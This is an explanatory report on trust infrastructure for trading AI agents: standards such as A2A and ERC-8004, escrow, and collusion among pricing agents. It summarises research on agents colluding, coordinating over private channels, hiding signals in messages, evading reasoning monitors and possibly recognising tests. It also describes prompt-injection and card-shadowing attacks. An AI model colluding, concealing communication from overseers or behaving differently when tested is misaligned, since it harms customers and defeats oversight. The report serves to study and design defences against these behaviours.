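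Each agent had its own company. If the designer's side failed to deliver, the client would naturally sue the designer's company, since a company can own property and be sued, whereas a program can't. Incorporation thus makes it clear who is bound, but it may make payment less certain, because a company's owners don't normally have to cover its debts. If the company had only 20 dollars, a client who had paid 100 in advance might lose the other 80. A court can sometimes make the owners pay if they used an empty company to commit fraud, but such a case would cost far more than the price of a logo.

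The reported account doesn't cover who would pay for a breach, or whether Shodai's smart contract held any money. If it held the full price until the client accepted the logo, the client could at least avoid paying for nothing. Recovering any further loss would depend on the company's assets, insurance or a guarantee from its owners. The deal also doesn't seem to have been between strangers, since both agents apparently came from ClawBank. A buyer's agent that received a similar offer from an unknown company should ask for a deposit or a guarantor before it pays, because an agent that can set up companies could default and then start a new one.

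## Which of these guarantees do today's agent standards supply?

Before a buyer's agent can ask an unknown seller for a deposit, it has to find the seller's agent and exchange messages with it. The main standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), A2A moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects an agent to tools and data.

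### What A2A signs

Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the licence trade would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer's agent downloads the seller's agent card from a standard address on the seller's website. The card describes the agent, its skills, where to send requests and how to log in.
2. The buyer's agent logs in and sends a message asking for an exclusive licence to the ten files.
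3. The seller's server opens a task, a record with its own ID that tracks the work.
4. The task's status changes as the work proceeds. It can pause for more information or for approval, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
5. The seller's agent attaches the files to the task.

The server must check the buyer's credentials on every request, and live systems must encrypt their traffic. The specification also has an optional procedure for signing agent cards, but none for signing messages, tasks or results.

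Signing a card makes any later change to it detectable. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted seller's card and changes only the address for requests. The copy would fail a check against the seller's key. But a card's signature can include a link to the public key, so the attacker could sign the copy with a new key and link to that key instead. The check would then pass unless the buyer's agent already knew which key belonged to the seller. Ghumare therefore treats deciding whether to trust the organisation behind a key as a separate step from checking the signature.

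Encryption protects messages in transit, but both ends share its keys, so a saved conversation can't serve as proof to a third party. The seller's server keeps the task's history and sets how much of it to return by default. A "completed" status is only the seller's own report. A server may use message IDs to detect duplicates but doesn't have to, so an agent that resends an order after a lost reply could buy twice.

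When a task pauses for approval, the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. A newer draft of the specification, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), leaves open what such an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. Each company has to settle these points in its own software.

### Who uses A2A and MCP

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but this is the sponsor's figure, and organisations can support a standard without using it much. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, an outside check, lists A2A as available on the agent platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but found no organisation that verifiably publishes an agent card on the open web. Most use therefore seems to happen inside platforms whose operators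 already know their customers. In industry consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues likewise found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately.

MCP is probably much more widely used. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys reporting more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in early 2026, although automated software builds inflate such counts. A seller could offer its files as an MCP tool for the buyer's agent to call. But according to *InterSAGE*, MCP's core specification defines neither an identity for agents nor a way for two agents to authenticate each other.

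### Registries for strangers

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) argued in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumes trust between the two agents, and proposed three blockchain registries to help strangers choose whom to deal with. Singh (2026) lists MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase as the authors' employers. The registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, while the standard was still a draft. RNWY, which sells identity services for agents, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week, but a registration doesn't show that an agent has ever traded.

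The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file with its A2A card, payment addresses and other details. The owner can transfer the token, and the reviews stay with its number, so a cheat could buy a good reputation. A cheat who bought a well-reviewed token for 200 dollars would recover the price once two buyers had each paid 100 dollars in advance.

In a 2025 revision of an agent standard on Ethereum's standards site, clients rate agents from 0 to 100 in a reputation registry. Suppose ten honest buyers give a seller 20 points each, and the seller creates 90 false clients that each give it 100. The seller's average is then 92. The revision warns of this and lets readers count only reviews from clients they choose, but a new buyer still has to find out which clients are real. Reviews can include proof of payment, though a seller can pay itself and lose only the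 fees.

The validation registry records scores from independent checkers. The agent's owner requests the check and names the checker, so a dishonest seller can name an accomplice. The standard leaves penalties for false scores to others. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread pointed out that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to the language model it runs. A seller could earn good reviews with a strong model, then switch to a cheap one and keep its review score.

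### Where the gaps are

The table adds two payment standards from earlier sections. AP2 records what a buyer authorised, and x402 carries payments to web services. "Specified" means the standard defines how to perform the function, at least for the part in brackets.

| Function | A2A | MCP | ERC-8004 | AP2 | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Optional (signed card) | Omitted | Specified (registry number) | Specified (signer's key) | Omitted |
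| Authority | Omitted | Optional (access to a server) | Omitted | Specified | Specified (one payment) |
| Integrity of messages | In transit only | In transit only | Specified (registry entries) | Specified (mandates) | Specified (payment authorisation) |
| Proof of conduct | Omitted | Omitted | Optional (checkers' scores) | Omitted | Omitted |
| Fair settlement | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
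| Dispute resolution | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Evidence only | Omitted |
| Compensation | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Left to the payment network | Omitted |

The guarantees in the upper rows mostly need an agreed format, which a standards group can write once. Those in the last three rows need someone to hold money, judge a claim or bear a loss in every deal that requires it. The draft standards ERC-8183 and PACT try to provide these guarantees through an evaluator and an escrow, and PACT also uses a deposit.

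Combining several standards doesn't by itself close the gaps. Suppose the buyer's agent finds the seller through ERC-8004, orders through A2A and pays through x402. A checker then gives the files a score of 0. The score goes into the registry, but the x402 payment doesn't depend on it, so the seller keeps the money even though each standard has worked as designed.

In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 12 systems and standards, including ERC-8004, AP2 and x402. None fully ensured that a buyer would accept only work that met the agreed terms. Seven did so only under extra conditions, and five did not do so at all. Good work may also never be accepted. In ERC-8183, for instance, an evaluator can refuse to answer, and the honest seller has no guaranteed alternative. In 840 test runs and a check of 11,648 cases, failures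 recurred between checking the work and paying for it.

The study's standard for full support allows no assumptions beyond sound cryptography and a working blockchain. A system that relies on secure hardware counts as conditional, even if the hardware is good enough for a 10-dollar purchase. The 12 systems aren't necessarily equally unsafe, so the result is a reason to ask what each one assumes.

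### Proposals to fill the gaps

InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, would add four layers to existing standards:

| Layer | What it adds | How it might apply to the licence trade |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Separate signatures for an agent's developer, code, operator and setting | A thief who takes over the seller's server can't pass off other code as the developer's |
| Discovery | Signed credentials for each skill and tool, tied to one agent | Another agent can't copy the seller's credentials into its own listing |
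| Trust negotiation | Permissions that can only shrink from one stage to the next | If the seller allows deals up to 200 dollars, no later setting can allow 300 |
| Accountability | A log of actions, signed with a key that the agent can't reach | An altered entry would show |

Nobody can yet tell how well this works. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave proofs, speed measurements and experience of real use to later publications. They describe identity, discovery, authentication, delegation and access control in detail. They only outline four other functions, including payment and accountability for actions, the two that would matter most in a dispute over the 100 dollars. They compared their design with more than 50 others and concluded that only theirs covers all four layers, but covering every layer doesn't show that a design works in practice.

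The accountability layer also does not use a shared ledger, because the team's earlier blockchain-based system had delays and fees. Without a ledger, the buyer has to trust whoever runs the protected software that holds the signing key.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, go further towards a working system, with reference code, an analysis of likely attacks and a worked example about translating a document. Their ten steps lead from a search for suitable agents to a signed "binding commitment" by the provider. The provider puts up no deposit at that point, so the promise is binding only if something else can enforce it. After the provider delivers its result, the requester alone decides whether to commit or abort, so a dishonest requester could keep the translation and abort. The protocol mentions compensation at this stage,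 but its ten steps do not specify who would pay it.

An individual draft at the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards, proposes an extension to A2A to address its unsigned messages. According to the draft, existing protocols provide no "non-repudiable evidence of what a counterparty asserted". Agents would put each message in a signed envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date, and send it over an encrypted session. The buyer could then prove that the seller's agent had said the files contained no personal data, but not that this was false. Proof-Carrying Messages, which attach evidence to such claims, have at least been tested by their author.

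The *RAILS* proposal by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan focuses on the lower rows. It specifies a clearing service that would decide whether an agent had met its obligation, who was at fault, how large the loss was and what payment should follow. The proposal's rule against making significant payments on weak evidence would not stop a checker that submitted false evidence of an approved type.

### Who can supply what, and where

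Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation owns every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a marketplace. The third is the open internet, where no authority covers both sides. The table applies this division to the licence trade.

| Guarantee | One owner | Shared rules | Open internet |
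|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The owner's staff and system records | The group's register of members | Credentials that the other side can check |
| Authority | Permissions set by the owner | Each member's limits, in terms the group has defined | A signed mandate |
| Record of messages | An internal log | A shared log, with each member signing its part | Messages signed by both agents |
| Fair settlement | Rarely needed | The marketplace's escrow | A smart contract or an escrow service both accept |
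| Disputes | A manager | An arbitrator named in the rules | A court, if the buyer can find the seller |
| Compensation | Rarely needed | Deposits, or a fund the members pay into | A deposit made before the trade |

An organisation can misjudge which setting it is in. A company that builds a chatbot for human customers may find that some customers send their own AI agents, which the company doesn't control. An agent can also leave a safe setting. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat channel to an attacker's bot. If a seller's agent lured a buyer's agent out of a marketplace this way, the marketplace's escrow and logs would no longer protect the buyer.

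Reid and colleagues list three tools for the shared-rules setting that bear directly on commitments. The first is a commitment device, such as a smart contract, which the operator of the shared system would provide. One company can't introduce it alone because the other side also has to accept it.

Reputation can also help if agents can't easily change their names. Even then, an agent may behave well until the stakes are high enough, then cheat once. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal. Fifty honest ten-dollar sales are little evidence that a seller would be honest with 5,000 dollars at stake.

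Reid and colleagues also suggest cancellation periods for high-value deals, with named arbitrators and agreed standards of evidence. A cancellation period can be unfair to the seller, though. If the buyer could cancel the licence to the files within seven days, it could copy them, ask for a refund and keep the seller from offering the files to anyone else that week. To prevent this, the period would have to end before the buyer's agent could open the files. Reid and colleagues offer all three tools as options that could help in principle, and don't measure how well any of them works.

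### Who should run the infrastructure

Marketplaces and payment networks are best placed to supply the guarantees in the lower rows of the table. They know their members, can hold or reverse a payment, and have the money to cover a refund. A buyer who has lost 100 dollars could file a complaint instead of a lawsuit. Visa and Mastercard already have schemes that check an agent's identity and its user's authorisation at the point of sale. But a private operator sets the fees and decides who may join. An expelled agent may lose its whole reputation, because reviews on one marketplace rarely count on another. Fees are a particular problem for tiny purchases, since a fixed card fee of 30 cents would be three times the price of a ten-cent request.

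Supporters of public blockchains want to avoid this dependence. CryptoSlate quotes Ethereum's official account as saying that ERC-8004 would let AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers". Anyone can register an agent, and every marketplace can read its record, but this openness also lets in false reviewers. A smart contract can hold a deposit under rules both sides read beforehand, with no manager who might favour a large customer. However, it can't judge a market report or refund a payment it has already released. Some gatekeepers remain, such as the operators that decide the order of transactions on many of these networks and the company that issues most of the digital dollars.

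The argument for public bodies is that they can solve problems no company or voluntary group can solve alone. A government could link agents to its register of companies, require deposits or insurance, and decide which signed records courts will accept. It also earns nothing from the trades. Reid and colleagues identify several such gaps for policymakers but do not recommend how to fill them. The drawbacks are slow procedures and national borders, since one country's register may not cover a seller in another.

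Official work is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-developed standards, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identifying and authorising software agents. Both mainly concern the upper rows of the guarantees table. At the IETF, the signed-envelope proposal, PACT and ATXN are only individual drafts.

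The rival camps meet in the same industry body. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) puts the foundation's membership at 247 organisations in August, including Visa, Wells Fargo and Alibaba. The payment company Stripe, the blockchain network TRON and several government organisations had joined by May, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The foundation is well placed to agree on formats that work everywhere, but it doesn't hold deposits or hear complaints, so a cheated buyer has to turn to somebody else.

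Different operators can do these jobs. If both agents in the licence trade belong to a marketplace with escrow, that escrow is probably the simplest choice. If they don't, a smart contract could hold the 100 dollars until the right files arrive. Neither would reliably stop the seller from licensing the files again elsewhere, so the buyer would still need a public register or a court.

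## Do binding commitments and signed records expose collusion or help it?

Escrow and signed records let a buyer deal safely with a seller it doesn't know. Two sellers could use the same tools to make a safe agreement with each other to keep prices high. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms a third party or defeats the purpose of the system they work in. Colluding sellers have the same problem as honest traders, because each can gain by breaking its promise. A court won't enforce their agreement, since price fixing is usually illegal, but a smart contract can enforce it without a court.

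Suppose a second seller has an equally good set of ten files, also worth 60 dollars to that seller if unsold. For simplicity, each seller's agent can quote only 140 or 110 dollars. The buyer takes the lower quote, or tosses a coin if the quotes are equal. If both agents quote 140 dollars, each seller has an even chance of gaining 80 dollars, for an average gain of 40 dollars.

Now let each seller put 30 dollars into a smart contract. A seller that quotes less than 140 loses its deposit to the other.

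| Quotes | Sellers' average gains without deposits | With 30-dollar deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Both quote 140 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| First quotes 140, second 110 | 0 and 50 | 30 and 20 |
| Both quote 110 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |

Without deposits, each seller earns more by quoting 110 dollars whatever the other quotes, so the buyer pays 110. The deposits make 140 the more profitable quote for each seller, so the buyer pays 30 dollars more. Any deposit above 10 dollars makes the cartel stable if each seller expects the other to comply. Above 25 dollars, complying is more profitable even for a seller that expects the other to cheat. The deposits cost the sellers nothing as long as both comply, and the scheme works even if they never deal with each other again.

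A cartel may not need deposits. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes contracts that commit a player to a plan for responding to other players' choices. The paper concentrates on investment, but sellers could use such contracts to keep prices high. If each seller's contract sets a price of 140 and automatically matches any lower quote, a seller that undercuts gains 25 dollars instead of 50, so it has no reason to undercut. Customers might welcome the promise to match prices.

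Either contract needs proof of what each seller quoted, and signed quotes provide it. Suppose the second seller secretly offers 110 dollars, and the buyer shows the signed offer to the first seller, hoping for a better price. The first seller can then use that offer to claim the deposit. Cartel members can cheat by offering secret discounts, but these are harder to hide when every quote is signed and every payment appears on a public ledger.

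### The side contract as evidence

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, studied a similar contest between contracts. A client pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and compares their answers. If the companies agree on the same wrong answer, they can save the cost of the work and the client may not notice. The paper proposes two contracts for the client and shows how the companies could defeat the first:

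1. Under the Prisoner's contract, each company puts down a deposit. If one cheats and the other is honest, the honest company receives the cheat's deposit, less some costs. Each company therefore has a reason to betray any plan to cheat.
2. The companies respond with a secret Colluder's contract. The one that proposed the plan pays the other a bribe, and whichever departs from the plan loses a second deposit. If that deposit is large enough, colluding pays best again.
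3. The client then offers a Traitor's contract, which forgives one company that follows the plan but reports it. The reporting company gives the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its deposit under the secret contract, and it also collects a reward from the client.

Each company now expects the other to report any collusion, so neither proposes it. The contract also penalises false reports. Dong and colleagues prove that if the companies act in their own interest, honest work is the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium. Running each contract on Ethereum cost less than a dollar, but a trusted third party still has to settle disputes.

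The same approach could break up the sellers' cartel. A seller that left by quoting 110 would gain 20 dollars instead of 40, so the marketplace would have to pay it more than 20 dollars to leave. If it instead kept quoting 140 and reported the cartel, it would lose nothing under the side contract, so immunity and a small reward would be enough. The marketplace can easily check the report if the side contract is public. In the version restated in *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), the Colluder's contract records the false result that the two parties agreed to give.

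Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, are more worried about such contracts. They argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts give agents three new ways to cause harm. Autonomy, in their terms, means nobody can easily stop a transaction or remove a contract. Anonymity makes both hard to trace to an owner. Automaticity means a contract pays out by itself, so wrongdoers can work together without trusting each other. All three would help the sellers, whose contract would keep punishing price cuts even if a regulator shut down one of the agents.

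Marino and Juels accept that these properties have gaps. A public ledger can help investigators work out who owns an address, exchanges can identify customers who convert their money, and some issuers of digital dollars can freeze funds. A cartel contract on a public ledger is also unusually good evidence, since it sets out the fixed price, the penalty and the date. To recognise an undercutting quote, the contract must also contain the public key that verifies each seller's signature, so anyone who knows the sellers' keys could search for it.

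This evidence is less useful if nobody looks for it or if the contract's terms are confidential. Marino and Juels mention blockchain networks that run agents confidentially inside secure hardware, where a side contract might be visible only to its members. Rewards for reporting would matter more in that case. Their paper also suggests limits on agents' spending, but these would do little to prevent a 30-dollar deposit.

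### What signed records show

Agents can also collude without a contract, and a log of signed messages helps more with some forms of collusion than others.

| Form | What the agents do | What signed messages show | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | Discuss a plan and accept it | The plan and whose keys signed it | Access to the messages, including private ones |
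| Tacit collusion | Keep prices high by reacting to each other, without discussing it | The prices each agent quoted | A test of how each agent reacts to a price cut |
| Hidden signalling | Give ordinary-looking messages a second meaning | The visible text and its sender | Limits on what messages can contain, or evidence from the agents' actions |

Even an open agreement may not appear in the log, because two dishonest agents can leave out the messages they exchange, as in PeerReview.

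Tacit collusion is harder to prove because high prices can have other causes. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish cheating. Their test copies a running market, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compares how the other seller behaves in the two markets. Both use the same random choices, so any difference comes from the price cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other matches the cut if it charges 1.63 in the next period. Some reaction is normal, since even a seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its price by about 29 to 44 percent of the cut.

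In one experiment, researchers trained small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied the model's last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each model then played a copy of itself, both kinds could earn about 96 percent of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, and a log of their prices would look much the same. But the models trained against the copying rival did not respond to a forced price cut, so cheating would have been profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival could learn to match the cut in full, which made cheating unprofitable, though only four of nine training runs produced this behaviour.

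Only one of the nine models tested on pricing with instructions but no training on the game punished price cuts. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one, so someone reading a signed log of their plans could infer a cartel that nobody was enforcing. Repeating the test on real agents would require copies of them, which their owners might refuse to provide.

An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it is colluding either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make it more or less competitive, and the extra profit ranged from 1 to 78 percent of what a monopoly would earn. Another copy of the model judged the written reasoning and put the probability of collusion between 32 and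 34 percent throughout. A panel of seven models did no better at spotting the change.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents that are supposed to work together can also collude. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting this in three settings: agents dividing up software tasks, hospital departments scheduling patients and sharing supplies, and agents arranging meetings. Each setting has a formula that scores the whole team's performance, so the researchers can measure how much colluding agents harm everyone else.

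The measure is regret, the gap between the best available result and the actual one. The team's regret is how far its total score falls short of the best possible total. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by acting differently while the others kept their choices. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. For example, if two coalition members each missed 1 point and the other four agents missed an average of 4, the coalition's advantage is 3.

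For a second measure, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. In a check on 36 transcripts, it agreed with human raters about as well as one human rater agreed with the others.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs where all the agents used one public channel. In another version, they told the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

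| Change from the public-channel runs | Private channel only | Private channel and told to maximise their own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The private channel alone raised the average message rating by 0.51 points, a statistically significant change. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real effect. The advantage increased in 11 of 19 models, and about half would be expected to show an increase by chance if the channel made no difference.

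Some models' messages also didn't match their actions. Agents running Kimi K2 planned to collude but didn't take the actions that would have benefited them, a pattern the paper calls "collusion on paper". GPT-4.1-mini showed nearly the opposite pattern. Over 50 paired runs, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 while its message rating rose by only 0.13. The researchers chose this model for extra runs because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is weak evidence about other models. But it shows how an investigator who relied on signed messages could accuse the wrong agents.

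Some of the suspicious messages may have been harmless. In one example, an agent uses the private channel to claim a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates, which would be good teamwork on a public channel. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Their tests were short, mostly used copies of one model, and assumed that the auditor knew which agents might be colluding.

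Two countermeasures worked well. In 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public one. This cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In a separate test, colluding agents spread a false claim that someone was unavailable for meetings. Other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases, but in none when they could check a tamper-proof record of that person's availability. A reliable record of the facts can therefore help even if nobody detects the collusion.

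In the hospital setting, coalitions also achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that distributed supplies. The equivalent in a marketplace might be an evaluator that decides when escrow pays out, so it makes sense to monitor such agents most closely.

### Borrowing from competition law

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) takes the methods authorities have developed through long experience with cartels and adapts them to AI agents.

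The simplest remedy is a sanction, such as fining an agent, restricting its tools or expelling it from the platform. In the two-seller example, the cartel earns each seller 15 dollars more than competition does, so if the marketplace detects one cartel in ten, it must fine each seller more than 150 dollars to make collusion unprofitable on average. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforcement in simulated markets that firms could divide among themselves. A system that enforced rules during the run and kept an append-only log reduced this collusion more than a written ban did. Fines worked less well in the DeepSeek pricing experiment, where a second model acting as a warden made little difference.

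An owner can escape sanctions on an agent by replacing it with a slightly changed copy. Idowu and colleagues add that it may be unclear which agent caused a pattern that emerged from many interactions. Fining the owner avoids the first problem, as long as someone can identify the owner.

Under leniency, the first cartel member to confess gets a lighter penalty or none. When the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. The Traitor's contract applies the same principle. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule for pricing agents. If other sellers retaliate against the first seller to cut its price, the rule guarantees that seller revenue. The guarantee may never cost anything, because it removes the threat of retaliation that keeps prices high.

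Agents could exploit these rewards by making false reports, or by taking turns to collude and confess. A reporter should therefore have to supply evidence that others can check, such as a signed message or a side contract. Leniency also works poorly against tacit collusion, because an agent that has merely learned to charge high prices may have no agreement to confess.

Monitors look for suspicious patterns in prices, messages and tool use. Random audits make it harder for agents to misbehave only when they expect no scrutiny. But agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating, and useful cooperation can resemble collusion. In the team experiments, the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task. That rule suited the test but would flag many harmless plans elsewhere.

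Market designers try to make collusion difficult from the start. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut its partners before they can see the bid and respond. Authorities also sometimes limit what competitors publish. The European Commission, for example, made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises that they weren't bound to carry out. Both measures conflict with the transparency that helps strangers trust one another. A marketplace could reduce the conflict by keeping signed quotes in a log that an auditor can read but rival sellers can't.

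Sealed bids made with a hash commitment need particular care because they could help a cartel check on its members. A seller that kept the random string used in its commitment could reveal it to a partner to prove that it had bid as agreed. The proof would be convincing because the commitment stops a bidder from changing its bid.

### Certifying agents that set prices

The DeepSeek study goes further and recommends that agents with written reasoning pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. In its experiment, each item cost $1 to supply. Competing sellers should charge about $1.47 and a monopoly about $1.93. Two agents told to maximise profit charged an average of $1.67 and earned 44 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90, but their share of that extra profit fell to 19 percent.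 The instruction made the agents worse at setting prices, so customers paid more and the sellers earned less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, which suggests that not every model fails this way.

The proposed certificate would depend on the prices and profits an agent achieves, regardless of what it writes. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often. Each agent would face copies of itself and opponents known to collude or compete. The certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and changing them or retraining the model would void it.

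One objection is that simple pricing games leave out changing demand, new competitors and other features of real markets. According to the proposal, though, collusion may be easier in real markets that are stable. A second objection is that the law generally lets people match a rival's price without an agreement, so banning agents from doing the same would hold them to a stricter standard. The proposal's explanation is that the law tolerates this because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain, and agents may not. Critics could also say that existing competition law is enough, or that certification would be expensive and premature while models are changing quickly.

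The certification proposal treats profits above the competitive level as a measure of collusion, but Tran and Yu found such profits in tests where no agent punished price cuts. An outcome test could still protect customers, who pay too much whatever the cause, but its result would be weak evidence for penalising a company as a member of a cartel. A regulator could check prices first, then force a price cut to see how rivals respond.

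An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently after passing it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests. The study suggests examining the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Regular price checks after deployment would be a further safeguard.

### When the protocol itself carries messages

Stopping hidden signals is a different task, which cryptographers have studied in detail. Many secure protocols assume that dishonest participants can already communicate in secret, but a protocol for poker or an auction should also prevent that. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) pointed out that a secure protocol can itself give cheats a way to communicate. Encryption needs random numbers, so a player can choose among many valid messages. A dishonest player can choose one that signals to an accomplice, and an observer can't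 distinguish it from a message chosen at random.

The definition of a collusion-free protocol starts from an ideal game in which each player sits in a sealed room and can talk only to an honest dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can coordinate no better with it than they could in the sealed rooms. They can still plan beforehand and signal through the moves the game allows. For example, a bidder can use its price to signal to anyone who is allowed to see it.

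Lepinski and colleagues meet this standard by separating the random part of the protocol from the game:

1. Before the game starts, the players generate the keys and random numbers they will need. A dishonest player could hide a message here, but it has no cards or other private information about the game yet.
2. Each player receives unpredictable numbers from the others in sealed envelopes. All the envelopes go on the table before anyone collects one. The numbers help determine the player's secret key, so even an accomplice can't know the key.
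3. During the game, all communication is public. For each move, there is only one message that the other players will accept. They stop the game if they see any other.

In step 3, each player must prove that its message is correct without revealing its cards. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs contain random choices, which would reopen the hidden channel. The protocol therefore uses a kind with only one acceptable proof for each statement.

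This works for any game with a fixed maximum length and moves that everyone can see. The paper proves that neither condition can simply be dropped, and that public messages are not enough without something like the envelopes. Ordinary poker qualifies, but a version in which players reveal only how many cards they are replacing, not which ones, does not. The protocol also does not prevent players from signaling outside it, such as with a cough or the timing of a message.

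Sealed envelopes don't suit agents on the internet. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) instead sends every message through a mediator that adds fresh randomness. This removes any message hidden in the sender's random choices but keeps the intended content.

To see how this can work with a simple commitment, take the small numbers from the Schnorr example, *p* = 23 and *g* = 2, and add a second public number, *b* = 3. A seller commits to a value *m* by picking a random *r* and sending *C* = gᵐ × bʳ mod *p*. If *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, then *C* = 9 × 9 mod 23 = 12. The mediator picks its own random number, say *s* = 6, and multiplies *C* by bˢ mod 23, which is 16. The result is 12 × 16 mod 23 = 8, which is still a commitment to 5 but with *r* + *s* = 8 as its random number. The receiving agent sees only the resulting commitment, which the seller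 could not control.

The protocol prevents collusion only if the mediator is honest. If it isn't, the participants can use it to talk freely, but the protocol still protects honest participants' privacy and the correctness of the result. A marketplace could be a suitable mediator for an auction among sellers if it earns more when they compete, but it would be a poor one if it took a percentage of each sale, because it would then gain from inflated prices.

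The 2008 work covered commitments and zero-knowledge proofs between two parties. The following year, *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extended the approach to any joint calculation among any number of parties. Each participant computes its next message jointly with the mediator, and the others receive only fresh commitments to that message. Under the earlier definition, a participant could signal by choosing the round in which to quit. Now the others learn only one bit of information, whether anyone quit, and can't tell who or when.

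The paper uses a real auction as a comparison. An Israeli health fund put bidding insurers in separate rooms and searched people for phones, and an auctioneer walked from room to room collecting bids. A server could do the auctioneer's job, as long as the bidders had no other way to communicate.

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that needs neither envelopes nor a mediator. Each party publishes one message in advance that fixes its later random choices. The parties can then feasibly produce only one acceptable set of messages for each statement they prove. Anyone watching can check the exchange and detect a deviation.

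A dishonest sender learns a random bit, 0 or 1, after the advance messages are public. The design is secure if the sender can't help the receiver guess the bit correctly noticeably more than half the time without the observer rejecting the exchange. This guarantee requires at least one of the two parties to have been honest when it published its advance message. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that the guarantee is otherwise impossible, except for statements that are easy to check without a proof.

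Fixing an agent's random choices in advance helps when the agent starts out honest and an attacker takes control of it later. If the agent fixes these choices before it reads any web pages, hidden instructions on a page can't make it leak its principal's price limit through the proofs. The attacker could still make it reveal the limit in an ordinary message.

### Why free-form language falls short

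Conversation between AI agents doesn't meet these conditions. A seller's agent can reject an offer in thousands of natural ways, and its choice of words can carry information. Fixing the model's random seed would remove one source of choice, but the principal's private instructions also affect the wording. Without seeing those instructions, an observer would need proof that they were acceptable and that the agent had followed them. Another model could reword every message, much as the mediator adds randomness, but there would be no proof that this removed every hidden meaning. The rewording might also change the terms of a contract.

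Typed messages come closer. They are forms with fixed fields, such as a file fingerprint, a price and a delivery date, and each field accepts a limited set of values. Idowu and colleagues recommend restricting messages to information the task requires. A price in whole dollars from 60 to 150 has 91 possible values, so it carries at most about 6.5 bits. Allowing only multiples of 10 reduces this to about 3.3 bits. Sending messages at fixed times and in a fixed order would limit signals through timing.

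A Schnorr signature uses a fresh random number each time, so an agent could hide information in its choice of number, even though the signature was added for accountability. A scheme with only one valid signature for each message and key avoids this. The fields also have to be checkable, because an agent could hide information in a made-up fingerprint just as it could in a sentence.

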